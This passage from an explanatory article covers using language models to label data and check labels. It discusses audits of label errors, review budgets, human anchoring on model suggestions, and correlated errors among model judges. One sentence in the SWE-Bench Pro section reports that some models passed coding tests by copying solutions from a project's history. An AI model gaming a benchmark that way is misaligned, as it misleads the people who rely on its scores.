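Agreement was 0.39 among the four different models and 0.49 between the two experts before their discussion. This comparison is rough, because two of the four models were small, but it is fairer than using GPT-4 with four prompts, which is closer to one person answering four times than to four people. The paper's conclusion that GPT-4 and PaLM2 come close to the agreement between experts is therefore too generous.

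The crowd workers were also an extreme case. Nahum and colleagues chose untrained workers with minimal qualifications and rejected 49% of their submissions, often because the worker had copied text in place of an explanation. The original annotators of MNBM, who had trained on two pilot studies, reached a kappa of about 0.70. The test therefore shows that models beat untrained crowd workers, but not that they beat the people who usually label such data.

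### What correction did to the models' scores

Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against both the original labels and the corrected ones. These are the accuracies for six of them:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM2 | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52% | 55% |
| DeBERTa, first trained on similar tasks | 87% | 87% |
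| DeBERTa, without that training | 76% | 73% |

The researchers had trained the two small DeBERTa models on other items from the same four datasets, so these models had probably learned some of the mistakes in the original labels. In the AUROC ranking, GPT-4 rose from third to first and the weaker DeBERTa model fell from second to eighth.

The gains for GPT-4 and PaLM2 are to be expected, because the experts could change a label only where the ensemble disagreed with it. With two possible labels, every change moved the label to the ensemble's answer, so the ensemble's score could only rise or stay the same. The size of the gains is still informative, because the experts judged each item without knowing which answer came from the models.

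However, the corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. The ensemble agreed with the original label on about 458 of the 640 items. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the ensemble's true accuracy would be 3.6 percentage points lower than its corrected score.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* found that models scored 11 to 23 points higher after humans verified and corrected 375 items. So wrong labels can make models look much worse than they are.

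### A flag can come from the prompt

A flag means only that the model disagrees with the existing label, which can happen for several reasons. Li, Sree and Ringenberg (2025) examined these reasons in a small test in *Assessing Crowdsourced Annotations with LLMs*. They asked GPT-4 to evaluate 113 crowd labels from MAVEN, a dataset that marks words in Wikipedia sentences with the type of event they describe. Human reviewers had already disputed 27 of these labels. GPT-4 disputed 26, but only 12 of those were among the 27 that the humans had disputed. We would expect an overlap of about six by chance.

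That leaves 14 apparent false alarms. The researchers traced six of them to the prompt, which gave each label's name but not its definition. In one sentence, the crowd had labelled the word "district" as "Placing". This fits the dataset's definition, which covers anything in a stable position, but not the everyday meaning of "placing", so GPT-4 rejected the label. Adding the definitions to the prompt would probably prevent many such flags.

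Another of the 14 seems to have been a real error that the human reviewers missed. The crowd had labelled "prevailed", in a sentence about a battle, as "Convincing" (persuading someone), and GPT-4 suggested "Winning".

Flagging lets an expert skip the labels that nobody disputes, but the expert still has to read each flagged item to tell these cases apart and decide which label is right.

### Spending a fixed review budget

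Some projects know how many labels their reviewers can read. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called ACT for choosing which labels to review within that limit. One model labels the data. A second model, or the same one with a new prompt, sees each item with its label and estimates the probability that the label is wrong. People then review the labels with the highest estimates until they reach the limit.

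Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o label six datasets, then tested six models, including GPT-4o itself, as checkers of those labels. Asking the checker to reason step by step before giving a score worked best on four of the six datasets. Step-by-step reasoning helped more consistently with checking than with labelling, perhaps because a wrong label often looks plausible until someone spells out why it doesn't fit.

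Each review budget matched GPT-4o's error rate. If 18% of its labels were wrong, people reviewed 18% of the dataset, so a perfect checker would have sent them every error and nothing else. The shares in the table were calculated from the published counts of false alarms, and those for the first two datasets are approximate.

| Dataset | Labels reviewed | Reviewed labels that were wrong, GPT-4o as checker | Reviewed labels that were wrong, best other checker |
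|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of animals and vehicles | 11.5% | 50% | 52% |
| Items of clothing | 21.8% | 50% | 53% |
| Car models | 9.6% | 24% | 34% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 48% | 49% |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 39% | 53% |
| Yes-or-no questions about medical scans | 30.2% | 57% | 60% |

A random sample of labels would contain the same share of errors as the whole dataset, so the second column also shows what reviewers would find without a checker. On the photos, the checker helped reviewers find about four times as many errors in the same time. Because the budget equals the number of errors, the last two columns also show what share of all the errors the reviewers saw. In most datasets, about half of GPT-4o's errors stayed in the data.

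On the irony dataset, which is the closest to our sarcastic comment, GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding its own errors (39% against 34%). The best of the other checkers did much better, but Lin and colleagues identified it after seeing the results, and a project would have to choose its checker in advance. They suggest testing several models on a small labelled sample, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the second most accurate as the checker.

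In slides for a conference talk, Lin and colleagues report that reviewing 20% of the data fixed about 60% of GPT-4o's errors. Reviewing more data fixed more errors, but at a slower rate, and on most of the datasets some errors surfaced only when people had reviewed everything. They recommend measuring the labeller's error rate first and then adding a margin, such as 10%, to the review budget.

Their main result is that models trained on the reviewed data were almost as accurate as models trained entirely on human labels. With the budgets in the table and GPT-4o as checker, the gap was less than two percentage points on every dataset except clothing, where it was 3.3 points. These small gaps are limited evidence that the checker works well, because the gap on the car dataset was 1.7 points even though reviewers saw only a quarter of the errors, and just 4.2 points with no review at all. The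 training method can also give unreviewed labels less weight, which limits the harm from errors that the checker missed.

The claimed saving of up to 90% of human costs comes from the car dataset, where people reviewed 9.6% of the labels. On the irony dataset, the saving was 66%. Both figures leave out the cost of labelling the sample needed to estimate the error rate. Lin and colleagues evidently used the datasets' existing labels as the reviewers' answers, which assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

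### Checking annotators while they work

RE-AD, a system from Uber's data-labelling business, checks people's work before they submit it. Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *RE-AD*, describe its use on written conversations that must follow a long guideline. A model first splits the guideline into separate rules and sorts them into three groups:

- Formatting rules, such as a limit of 150 words per message, which ordinary program code checks.
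- Simple rules, such as a greeting in the first message, which a small and fast model (Gemini 3 Flash) checks.
- Subjective rules, such as a professional tone, which a stronger model (Gemini 3 Pro) checks after writing a short rationale.

The checks run in parallel, with a median time of 2.3 seconds. Annotators see any problems as suggestions, which they can follow or dismiss.

To measure accuracy, Malreddy and colleagues generated artificial conversations that followed 20 rules and then inserted one violation into each.

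| Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 100% |
| Simple | 91% | 82% |
| Subjective | 40% | 88% |

Three in five flags about subjective rules were false alarms, largely because violations were rare. With one violation among 20 rules, only 5% of the checks should raise a flag. With a recall of 88%, wrongly flagging just 7% of the rules that a conversation follows lowers precision to about 40%. The reference answers are also uncertain, because another language model decided whether each conversation followed the simple and subjective rules. Some of the false alarms may be reasonable disagreements about what counts as professional.

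Gemini 3 Pro did better on subjective rules when it checked all 20 rules in one prompt than when the guideline was split up, with an F1 score of 0.61 instead of 0.55. This is probably because tone depends on the whole conversation and on several rules at once. But the single prompt took 36.9 seconds, which is too slow for someone waiting to continue.

During a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the problems that RE-AD flagged. Malreddy and colleagues call the other 18% false positives. The 82% is decent evidence that annotators found the suggestions useful, but it doesn't measure precision, because an annotator may accept a wrong suggestion to save time or dismiss a correct one. No expert checked the accepted changes to confirm the figure, and it doesn't show how many mistakes the system missed. Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the interface and the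 annotators' growing experience may also have affected it.

### Auditing a coding test

Coding benchmarks often use a small program in place of a label. SWE-Bench Pro gives a model a problem from a real software project, then runs hidden tests to decide whether the model's code solves it. If the tests are wrong, the model gets the wrong mark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI withdrew this recommendation on 8 July, after an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

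OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read each task's instructions, its tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 as suspect. These tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, examined each suspect task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project's code. A researcher then read their summaries, made the final decisions, and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined every suspect task. They judged the tasks before seeing the automated analysis and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

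The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a fault in which the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. It also reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases. On OpenAI's own page, that figure refers to the categories of fault that the agents' review had identified, such as overly strict tests or vague instructions, not to the share of tasks on which the two reviews agreed.

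Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, so between 163 and 200 tasks must be on both lists. The engineers therefore found between 49 and 86 broken tasks that the agents' review did not, and the agents' review found at most 37 that the engineers did not.

The engineers' and agents' reviews differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (roughly 69), compared with 4.1% (roughly 30) in the agents' review. Such faults are probably harder to notice because they don't produce a suspicious failure. The engineers also found several faults in one task more often than the agents did.

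The engineers may have been too strict in other cases. Instructions that look incomplete can make sense to someone who knows the surrounding code's conventions, and OpenAI gave the agents access to that code partly for this reason. So the engineers' figure of 249 isn't necessarily right, even though five of them reviewed each task.

Models can also pass broken tasks. The best pass rate OpenAI gives is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even a model that solved all 482 tasks the engineers did not list as broken would have needed to pass 105 broken ones to reach that score. Weak tests make broken tasks easier to pass, and The Decoder reports that some models had copied solutions from a project's history. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise some models' scores and lower others'.

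The audit's biggest gap is that neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. If 5% of those were broken, that would add about 22 broken tasks to the total. Tests that check too little may well be common among them, because the filter relies on failed attempts and these tests let wrong solutions pass.

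## Do human reviewers still correct the model after seeing its answer?

Sending a doubtful label to an expert only helps if the expert notices when the label is wrong. Seeing the model's label can change how the expert reads the comment, and the obvious review design shows both together, with a button to accept the label.

Anchoring is a reviewer's tendency to move towards an answer they saw before judging, whether it came from a machine or a person. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. An expert might notice the sarcasm in the comment about the six-year-old at once if no label is shown, but may take the thanks at face value and click "accept" if "not harassment" is already filled in.

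Suppose experts review 1,000 labels at $0.50 each, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Working independently, they would catch 90 of the errors and miss 10. If seeing the model's labels makes them accept half of those 90, 55 errors remain. The review costs $500 either way, and the project can describe every label as checked by an expert.

### 410 crowd workers and 20 themes

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether people still correct a model after seeing its answer, in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main task, workers read excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the pandemic, and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

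Five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts in every version of the task. A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's choices as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and with conversations from Boston.

The suggestions didn't save time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 66 seconds with highlighted answers and about 78 seconds with either list. Some of the extra time probably went on answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the groups with suggestions answered.

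Workers who saw suggestions on the New York task felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed the test questions about as often as the control group.

The largest effect was on the labels. This table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the workers also chose:

| Workers who had to choose the theme | No suggestions | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
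| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions, so telling workers that the list came from AI changed the majority result by at most six percentage points. This suggests that the effect comes more from anchoring than from a special trust in machines. As the last row shows, five people who see the same suggestion agree more often, whether or not it is right, so agreement between reviewers is a poor check here.

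The suggestions could also change a study's conclusions. Without them, workers identified reliance on data as a motive in only 4 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. With GPT-4's list, they identified it in 19, and it tied for second most common.

This experiment shows that the reviewed labels were no longer independent of the model, but not that they got worse. The themes were subjective, unaided workers often disagreed, and someone choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one that a suggestion would bring to mind.

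### Scoring a model on labels it suggested

Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's majority labels to score the models. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from changes in the human answers.

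Trained annotators have shown the same effect. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), five students who had spent months marking the grammar of sentences corrected the output of two parsers, programs that mark which word each word in a sentence depends on and how the two are related. The students didn't know where the output came from. They had to remove a mark beside each word to approve it, so they couldn't approve a sentence by skipping it.

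The table gives the share of words that each parser got right, depending on which labels counted as the truth:

| Labels used as the truth | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A person's work, corrected by another person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human labels, but each scored three to four points higher than the other on labels made by correcting its own output. Each also scored higher on labels corrected from the other parser's output than on the human labels, presumably because the parsers shared some mistakes that reviewers didn't fix.

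Quality also suffered. Where the versions differed, a student who hadn't worked on the sentence preferred the human version 57 to 64% of the time. Two people had worked on that version and only one on each of the others, so anchoring may not explain the whole difference.

The same problem can distort the cut-off for human review. If a model makes 24 errors on a gold sample of 500 comments, the approximate upper bound on its error rate is 6.4%, which is above a 5% target. If the experts see the model's labels while creating the gold set and accept half the errors as correct, they count only 12. The bound falls to 3.5%, and the project accepts labels that it should have sent for review. Experts should therefore label a gold set without seeing the model's answers.

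### Planted wrong suggestions

A project can measure deference by planting suggestions it knows to be wrong and counting how often reviewers accept them. It also needs a baseline, because reviewers get some items wrong without any help. The harm from a wrong suggestion is

error rate with the wrong suggestion − error rate on the same items without a suggestion.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) collected both figures. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting the student's effort. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, and the researchers arranged for 4 in every 20 to be wrong. In each cell, the tutors' figure comes first and the crowd workers' second.

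| What reviewers saw | Wrong on items where the model was wrong | Accuracy on all items | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 52% / 54% | 70% / 71% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Label only | 66% / 76% | 70% / 74% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Label and written reasons | 75% / 80% | 73% / 75% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Label and highlighted phrases | 65% / 79% | 71% / 76% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Label, reasons and highlights | 72% / 84% | 73% / 77% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

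When reviewers saw only the model's label, wrong suggestions raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 points and the crowd workers' by 22. The crowd workers got 76% of these items wrong with the suggestions, but they got more than half wrong without them, so deference to the model explains only part of the 76%.

The model's suggestions made people more accurate overall than they were alone, but the model alone would have scored 80%. In 100 items, tutors who saw only the label fixed about 7 of the model's 20 errors and changed about 16 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. Review would look better in a routing pipeline, where people see mostly doubtful labels and so have fewer right answers to get wrong.

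Reviewers also catch some types of planted error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The form attributed each figure to "the AI", although the researchers had chosen them all. Workers caught 82% of the typing errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the written rules.

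That 31% doesn't measure deference alone, because no group worked without suggestions. The rules themselves were hard. In one table, the suggested figure was right but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Still, a project that plants only obvious errors will overrate its reviewers. In our dataset, the useful test is a politely sarcastic comment labelled "not harassment", since almost anyone would reject that label on an open insult.

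Beck and colleagues also tried to change how carefully people checked. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, nor did starting the task with three wrong figures instead of three right ones. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures.

The design of the form had a small effect. When workers had to enter the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a project whose main aim is to catch errors should not make accepting a figure easier than rejecting it.

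### Do experts defer less?

Most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

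Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The drop in accuracy reflects both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so the harm alone is probably smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Right advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy to below that baseline.

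A breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training protected doctors from automation bias. It involved only about 20 residents, who read case descriptions instead of images.

Reviewers who defer less to the model don't always produce better labels. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong suggestions more often than the crowd workers did, but they also rejected more correct ones and were less accurate overall. The tutors may not have had the expertise a labelling project needs, since they scored 70% without help and calling every example effective would have scored 65%.

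### Showing reasons or a rival answer

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, showing people the model's written reasons made them more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. The benefit of accepting more right answers was roughly offset by the harm of accepting more wrong ones, so accuracy didn't improve significantly, but people took over 70% longer per item. Highlighting phrases took about as long and had no clear effect on how much people deferred to the model.

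*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) likewise found that people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and with each other. For our comment, the model's explanation might be that the writer thanks the editor and mentions a child in a friendly way, which would draw the reviewer's attention to the same words that led to the model's error.

Another option is to show reviewers two conflicting answers without naming their sources, so that they don't treat either as the suggested answer. Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues (2026) did this in *QuanReview* to correct a dataset of figures from humanitarian reports, such as the number of people affected by a flood. Reviewers saw the existing human annotation and GPT-4.1's version as "Annotation 1" and "Annotation 2", in random order. They could accept either, combine parts of both, or flag the case for fresh annotation.

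Eight reviewers settled 3,150 cases. They combined the two versions in 83%, kept the human version unchanged in 17% and accepted the model's version unchanged in under 1%. So they didn't simply approve the model's work. But the study had no comparison group that knew the sources, and reviewers may recognise a model's style even when its output is unlabelled. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) also argues that seeing two conflicting outputs reduces anchoring, but doesn't test this. Neither paper reports how reviewing time compares with that for other ways of showing a case.

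### Labelling before seeing the model's answer

In blind review, the expert labels the item without seeing the model's answer, and the project team then compares the two answers. This removes anchoring on the model's label. It adds little time when a label takes one click, because most of the work is reading the item. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, judging without a suggestion took less than a second longer than checking a bare label.

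Suggestions can save more time when the answer takes work to enter. *AnnoABSA* (2026), a tool for marking opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, although the test had only eight pairs of measurements. But in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators who corrected a machine's analysis of sentence meaning worked only slightly faster. Their annotations were more varied but followed the guidelines slightly less well.

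Blind review also prevents the model from helping reviewers catch their own mistakes. One compromise is to show experts the model's answer after they have chosen a label, then let them revise their choice. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order for labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, and the model found some labels that people had missed. One was "vegetarian" for an Italian speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

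Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to label 50 knee X-rays as showing arthritis or not, and recorded their answers before and after they saw a classifier's. The classifier was right on 35 of the X-rays. After seeing its answers, the students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain in accuracy of 4.9 percentage points.

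The students made 765 decisions on the 15 items the classifier got wrong, so at most 8% of those decisions went from right to wrong. Chen and colleagues found more harm when people saw the suggestion from the start. But the tasks and people differed between the studies, and Baltay and colleagues had no group that saw the classifier's answer first.

The students' gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the classifier had learned from the same public collection of labels used to score them. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents graded the X-rays again and called 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, the net gain was only 1.5 points by the panel's labels. Most of the original gain came from the indeterminate images, where the classifier moved students towards the collection's labels. The panel isn't a perfect standard either, since its members often disagreed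 before they discussed the cases.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) found that 19 veterinary radiologists took no longer when they made a provisional decision before seeing the model's answer than when they saw it from the start. A project that has experts label first should save their first and final answers, since the first is their independent judgement and comparing the two shows how often the model's answer changed it.

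## Does a second model catch the first model's errors?

Experts are expensive, and an expert who sees the model's answer may just accept it. A project can instead have a second model label every item and send people only the items on which the two models disagree. The first model labelled the comment about the six-year-old "not harassment" with 93% confidence. A second label costs a fraction of a cent, but it helps only if the second model detects the sarcasm that the first one missed.

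### Correlation and the errors that remain

When a labeller and a reviewer are each right on 90% of 1,000 comments, between 10 and 100 of the labeller's 100 errors survive the review. The correlation between their errors shows where in that range a pair of models falls. To calculate it, we write a 1 for each comment a model gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right, do the same for the other model, and correlate the two lists. If both models have an error rate e and their errors have a correlation r, the chance that the reviewer is wrong where the labeller is wrong is

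e + (1 − e) × r

The table applies this to our 1,000 comments, with two possible labels and experts who settle every disagreement correctly.

| Correlation between errors | Comments the experts read | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 144 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 108 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 64 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

As the correlation rises, the models disagree less often, so the review gets cheaper and looks more reassuring while it catches fewer errors.

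For more than two models, researchers convert the average correlation into an effective number of votes. Averaging k independent votes divides the random variation by k. If the votes' errors have an average correlation r, the variation falls only to (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of its original size. The number of independent votes that would reduce it by the same amount is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 therefore count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The formula measures how much the votes repeat each other, so it can't predict how accurate their majority will be.

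### Nine models and a hundred people

The figure of 2.18 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, the dataset with a hundred human labels per item. A model's label counted as wrong if it differed from the one most people had chosen.

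| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

For the last row, Kohli simulated votes by drawing each model's answer at random, based on how often that model gave the same answer to items with the same correct label and a similar level of human disagreement.

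On 1,000 MNLI items, all nine models were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51 (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on less than one item. The models gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. A project that accepted unanimous labels and sent the rest to experts would have them read 681 items, and one in eleven of the labels it accepted would still be wrong.

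More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene model, which assumes independent errors, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. On AlphaNLI it closed 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent errors, the best result from any method that worked consistently. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI. No set of weights can recover the right answer when all nine models give the same wrong one.

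Changing the prompt didn't help either. With reworded instructions, labels in reverse order or more randomness, the nine models still counted as 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94 and the majority vote's accuracy to 69.2%.

A project might do better to use only the best model, but it needs a gold set to identify it. The best model was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

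Kohli also estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same items. This comparison favours people, because their own majority defines the right answer. If most people misread an item in the same way, the calculation counts them as right.

### Different developers, similar errors

Choosing models from different developers made little difference in Kohli's test. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

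Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one public leaderboard, Helm, and 349 on another, run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time on Helm and 13% on Hugging Face.

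Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model. So more accurate models tend to choose the same wrong answers, even when they come from different companies.

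Models can easily exceed random choice on this measure, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models err on the same question. For a harassment dataset with two labels, it would always be 100%, since two wrong models can only give the same wrong label.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often newer models err together when picking the better of two chatbot answers. They first tested five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt. These ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent votes. That is better than Kohli's 2.18, but the judges were right only about 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

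Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, and the models were right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. The researchers didn't identify the cause.

The errors of strong and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, which might suggest using a small model as the reviewer. This table estimates the outcome for 1,000 labels from a strong model that is right 92% of the time, again assuming two possible labels and experts who make no mistakes.

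| Reviewer | Items the experts read | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| Another strong model, correlation 0.56 | 65 | 48 |
| Small model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 348 | 36 |
| Imaginary strong model with independent errors | 147 | 6 |

The small model's errors are nearly independent of the labeller's, but it makes so many that experts would have to read five times as many items to catch 12 more errors. A good reviewer needs both accuracy and independence. Strong models aren't both accurate and independent, and the last row shows how much a project loses as a result.

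### A blind spot inside a good average

Models can share a serious blind spot even when the average correlation between their errors is low. Suppose nine models each get 10% of comments wrong. One comment in a hundred is politely sarcastic, and all nine models give every such comment the same wrong label. Their other errors are independent. The average correlation is then 0.09, and the nine models count as 5.2 votes, more than twice as many as Kohli's.

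The measured correlation can fall while the majority vote gets worse. Hossain and colleagues showed this by altering reference labels so that a group of judges with a shared bias appeared to fail together. When they altered 20% of the labels, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the ten judges seemed to count as 6.0 votes instead of 3.4. But only 79% of the decisions with at least three-quarters of the votes were right, compared with 90% when they altered 5%. The case was artificial, but it shows that a low average correlation doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

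### Why cascades save money but gain little accuracy

HyPAC arranges a fast model and a more expensive reasoning model in a cascade. It keeps the fast model's confident labels and sends the remaining items to the reasoning model as a fallback.

Suppose the cheap model keeps 600 of 1,000 comments. If we also ran the fallback on those 600, the results might be:

| | Fallback right | Fallback wrong |
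|---|---|---|
| Cheap model right | 540 | 10 |
| Cheap model wrong | 6 | 44 |

The other 400 comments get the fallback's label either way. Compared with using the fallback for everything, the cascade gains the 10 comments that only the cheap model gets right and loses the 6 that only the fallback gets right, a net gain of 4 comments, or 0.4 percentage points. The 44 shared errors stay in the dataset under both arrangements.

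A cascade can be more accurate than its fallback model alone only if the cheap first model is right, and confident, on some items that the fallback gets wrong. The first model also needs to send the items it gets wrong to the fallback when the fallback would get them right.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether very different kinds of model meet these conditions. They compared Jev, which was overconfident in the earlier study of text annotation, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The other three reason in writing before they answer. All four judged texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria, in nine datasets with 5,003 judgements.

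Seven of the nine sets used graded scales, and Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%. This baseline is high because it accounts for how often each model gives the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The result was similar for a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, with 86.5% repeated against 47.9% expected. More expensive language models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

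The three language models together disagreed with Jev in only 10 of 252 chances, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check confident labels with another model.

It also explains why the cascades gained so little. With the three cheaper language models as fallbacks, cascades that started with Jev beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points, even though the researchers chose the cut-off on the same data they scored. In the main runs, they chose the cut-off on one half of the data and tested it on the other, and the cascades did worse than the best single model on six of the nine sets.

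On seven of the nine sets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language model at less than half its cost. That is a good reason to use a cascade, but the fallback can't catch errors in labels it never sees.

### When the gold label may be wrong

All these studies treat the human label as the truth. If the human label is wrong, several models that correctly reject it will appear to share an error.

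This effect can be large for accurate models. Suppose two models are each right 96% of the time with independent errors, and 4% of the gold labels are wrong in a task with two possible answers. Each model would then appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, not far below the 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of noisy labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this result for the small models, which make so many real errors that a few wrong gold labels have little effect. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect for the strong models.

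Looking only at confident errors makes the problem worse, because a model that confidently rejects a human label is often right, as Nahum and colleagues found. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors were in sets with several human raters per item, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. Some of the 96.0% may therefore be reasonable answers to unclear cases. But across all of Jev's errors, not just the confident ones, the language models repeated its answer more often than expected on every graded set, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven.

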